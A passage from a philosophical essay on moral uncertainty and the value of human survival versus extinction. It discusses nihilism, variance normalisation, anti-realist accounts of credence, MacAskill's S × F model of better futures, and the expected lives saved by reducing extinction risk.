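Under nihilism, nothing has value, so the values of survival and extinction are undefined rather than zero, which makes nihilism harder to set aside. MacAskill argued in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to include moral uncertainty in an expected value. If we are 99% confident that survival is worth a million and 1% confident in nihilism, we have to add 990,000 to 1% of an undefined value. The sum is undefined, however small our confidence in nihilism is. He also argued that the principle Ross used to dismiss nihilism leads people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

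Theories on which some outcomes are incomparable cause the same trouble. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who has 99.99% confidence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a theory on which benefits to different people can't be compared. She can save a hundred lives or cure a different person's headache. On utilitarianism, saving the lives is worth 1,000,000 and curing the headache is worth 1. The other theory is compatible with any numbers for the two, including a trillion for the headache, and 0.01% of a trillion is 100 million. So it seems she can't say the lives should come first.

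Their solution is to rescale the theories so that the values each assigns to the options have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Even a version of the incomparability theory that strongly favoured the headache would then have no more at stake than utilitarianism, so the 99.99% would determine the choice. This matters for extinction because survival and extinction involve different people, and Morton thought such outcomes might be incomparable.

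It is less clear how rescaling could help with nihilism, which gives no ranking to rescale. We might follow Ross after all and leave nihilism out, though this would violate some attractive principles of rationality. Or we could follow Carlsmith and ask what we would still want if nihilism were true, which at least gives us something to add up.

### Comparing the stakes

Omar is 20% confident in the total view and 80% confident in Ruth's valuation. This split might reflect his metaethics. Perhaps he thinks he would be a total utilitarian if moral realism were true, and would otherwise trust his feelings about gambles. To combine the two views, he has to decide what they agree on.

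If the modest future is worth 1 on both views, the vast future is worth a million on the total view and 2 on the other, for an average of about 200,000 when weighted by Omar's confidence in each. A 0.1 percentage point cut in extinction risk is then worth 200 modest futures. But Omar could instead assume that the vast future has the same value on both views, say 2. The modest future would then be worth only two millionths on the total view and 0.8 on average. That would make the vast future 2.5 times as good as the modest one, and the cut would be worth only 0.0025 modest futures. Omar's confidence in each view and the rankings of gambles they support are the same in both cases.

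*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* sets this problem aside by considering only cases where we can compare amounts across theories, and notes that the calculation would otherwise be undefined. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that such comparisons are often possible, and that the reason someone came to doubt a theory can help them make the comparison. Their example is Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' but now suspects that everyone's matters equally. If she changed her mind because she realised that it is arbitrary whom she is related to, she should raise the weight she gives strangers' welfare to the level of her family's. If the simplicity of utilitarianism attracted her, she should instead lower the weight she gives her family's welfare to the level of strangers'.

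Omar might reason similarly. If he began to doubt Ruth's valuation because he saw that the last group of lives matters as much as the first, he should keep the value of the modest future fixed and accept the average of 200,000. But if he began to doubt it because he felt that a modest future would be a pitiful waste of what was possible, he should keep the value of the vast future fixed.

Where there is no basis for comparing theories, the three authors recommend equalising their variance. If the options are extinction, a modest future and a vast one, this makes the vast future worth about 2.4 modest ones. The method prevents a theory from winning just because it uses bigger numbers. But Mogensen notes that with only two options, it makes the stakes equal on every theory, so the more probable theory always wins. Suppose Omar is 60% confident that a peaceful extinction would be very slightly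 better than survival and 40% confident that it would be the greatest loss in history. If he equalised variance, he would choose extinction, which seems reckless.

Theories with infinite stakes are a more extreme case. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but has a 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong, and 1% of infinity is still infinity. Similarly, any credence that extinction is infinitely bad would outweigh every finite consideration, unless we also gave some credence to the view that it is infinitely good. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that people who are certain of their ethics face the same problem if they give any credence to the existence of heaven, and hope that one solution will work for both cases.

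Mogensen shows that averaging across theories can also push us in a predictable direction. The critical level is the welfare above which a new life counts as an improvement. It is zero on the total view and higher on some rival views, but he knows of no plausible theory of this kind on which it is below zero. Doubt about the total view can therefore only raise the average. Someone who is 70% confident in the total view and 30% confident in a critical level of 10 would mostly act as if the level were 3. If future people all had a welfare of 2, she would then prefer a peaceful extinction, even though she was fairly sure that their lives would make the world better.

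Doubt about how much suffering matters has a similar effect, because many people give suffering more weight than happiness and hardly anyone gives it less. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that someone who takes this into account should count bad things between four and ten times as much as good ones. In the earlier formula, *w* is then between a tenth and a quarter, so a peaceful extinction would be a loss only if future happiness were more than four to ten times as great as future suffering.

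### Can anti-realists be unsure?

All of this assumes that people can have degrees of confidence in a theory of value. *Realism and Rationality*, an online essay, questions whether a committed anti-realist can. Normative uncertainty is usually uncertainty about normative facts, and such an anti-realist thinks there are none. Idealising subjectivists can easily reply that they are unsure what they would want after reflection.

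Expressivists have more difficulty accounting for expected value. *Moral Uncertainty* explains that moral judgements can vary both in how confident we are and in how important we think the matter is. For example, Omar has low confidence that losing the vast future would be an enormous loss and high confidence that it would be a moderate one. Calculating an expected value means multiplying confidence by importance. But if moral judgements express desires, and desires vary only in strength, then using strength to measure importance leaves nothing to measure confidence.

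How strongly someone wants to have a desire is an unreliable measure of their confidence, because they can have irrelevant reasons for wanting it. If a demon threatened to harm your family unless you wanted to keep all your promises, you would strongly want to have that desire, but you would be no more confident that promises matter.

Other expressivists think that a moral judgement expresses a belief as well as a desire. On this view, a utilitarian expressivist approves of whatever produces the most happiness and is, say, 70% confident that human survival would. This accounts for doubts about what the future will contain, but not for doubts about whether happiness is what matters or how large *w* should be. Without a solution to this problem, an expressivist can still compare survival with extinction using her own values, but she can't divide her credence between Ruth's values and the total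 view.

### Survival or a better future?

So far, we have assumed that survival leads directly to the vast future, which is optimistic. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction. *F* is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

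MacAskill illustrates the model with figures close to his own views, an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.1. Raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Raising *F* by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is eight times as much. Eliminating the 20% risk entirely would add only as much as raising *F* from 10% to 12.5%. If *F* were 0.9, raising *S* by one point would add 0.009, and raising *F* by one point would add 0.008. In this model, raising *S* by a point adds more than raising *F* by a point whenever *F* is greater than *S*.

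MacAskill says that the model doesn't require moral realism, because an anti-realist can measure *F* by the preferences she would have after reflection. But *F* may then differ from person to person. Suppose the vast future is the best feasible one and survival would bring only the modest one. For Ruth, *F* is 0.5. With *S* at 0.8, raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.005 by her standards, and raising *F* by one point still adds 0.008, so the two are close. On the total view, *F* is one millionth, and raising it by one point is worth 800,000 times as much as raising *S* by one point.

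This is the opposite of what we might have expected from the gamble. If we value the vast future at a million, preventing extinction looks overwhelmingly important if survival leads to that future, but almost pointless compared with improving the future if it doesn't. If survival gave a 90% chance of the vast future and a 10% chance of the modest one, *F* would be about 0.9 on the total view and 0.95 for Ruth, so both would put survival first. Which to prioritize therefore depends heavily on the forecast, including whether later people would, on reflection, reach roughly the same conclusions as we would.

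The comparison also leaves out how difficult each kind of progress is. If a point of survival takes a tenth of the effort of a point of *F*, the same effort adds 0.01 through survival and 0.008 through *F*, even with MacAskill's figures. He says the strongest argument against his view is doubt about whether anyone can improve the far future. But he also thinks a world that barely avoids extinction is probably less well run than other worlds, so the futures we save may be worse than average.

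Pessimists can use the model too, if we let *F* be negative. With an *F* of −0.1, a point of survival takes away 0.001, but a point of *F* still adds 0.008. They can therefore agree with optimists about making the future better while disagreeing about whether to prolong it. (Option value gives even pessimists some reason to favour survival.)

### Eight million lives

If an asteroid or a war killed everyone alive, about eight billion people would die. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation. This estimate doesn't depend on what happens in the long-term future, and the case for preventing these deaths depends little on which metaethical view is true. A realist can say that the deaths are objectively bad. Expressivists and subjectivists can condemn them by values that nearly everyone has, and a nihilist who loves her family will want to prevent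 them. Carlsmith similarly thinks that basic judgements about suffering and flourishing hold up across metaethical views.

Not everyone would conclude that we should prevent the catastrophe. If Crisp is right that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony, the suffering in a long future could outweigh even eight billion deaths. This argument is about what else the future would contain, and a realist or an anti-realist could make it too.

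In practice, the deaths alone may be enough to justify reducing the risk. If other projects can save a life for $5,000, spending up to $40 billion on the 0.1 percentage point cut would be worthwhile even for someone who gave no weight to people who don't yet exist. Ruth would probably spend more, because 0.002 of a modest future is equivalent to 200 million lives if that future contains 100 billion.

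The deaths alone don't make extinction special, though. If only deaths count, preventing Parfit's 99% war is worth 99% as much as preventing the war that kills everyone, so a government should work on the 99% war first if it is even 2% more likely and equally easy to prevent. And if humanity is going to die out peacefully through infertility, a cure saves no one's life. How much to spend on finding one then depends almost entirely on how much the last generation would mind and on whether we use Ruth's figure of two, Omar's 200,000 or the total view's million.
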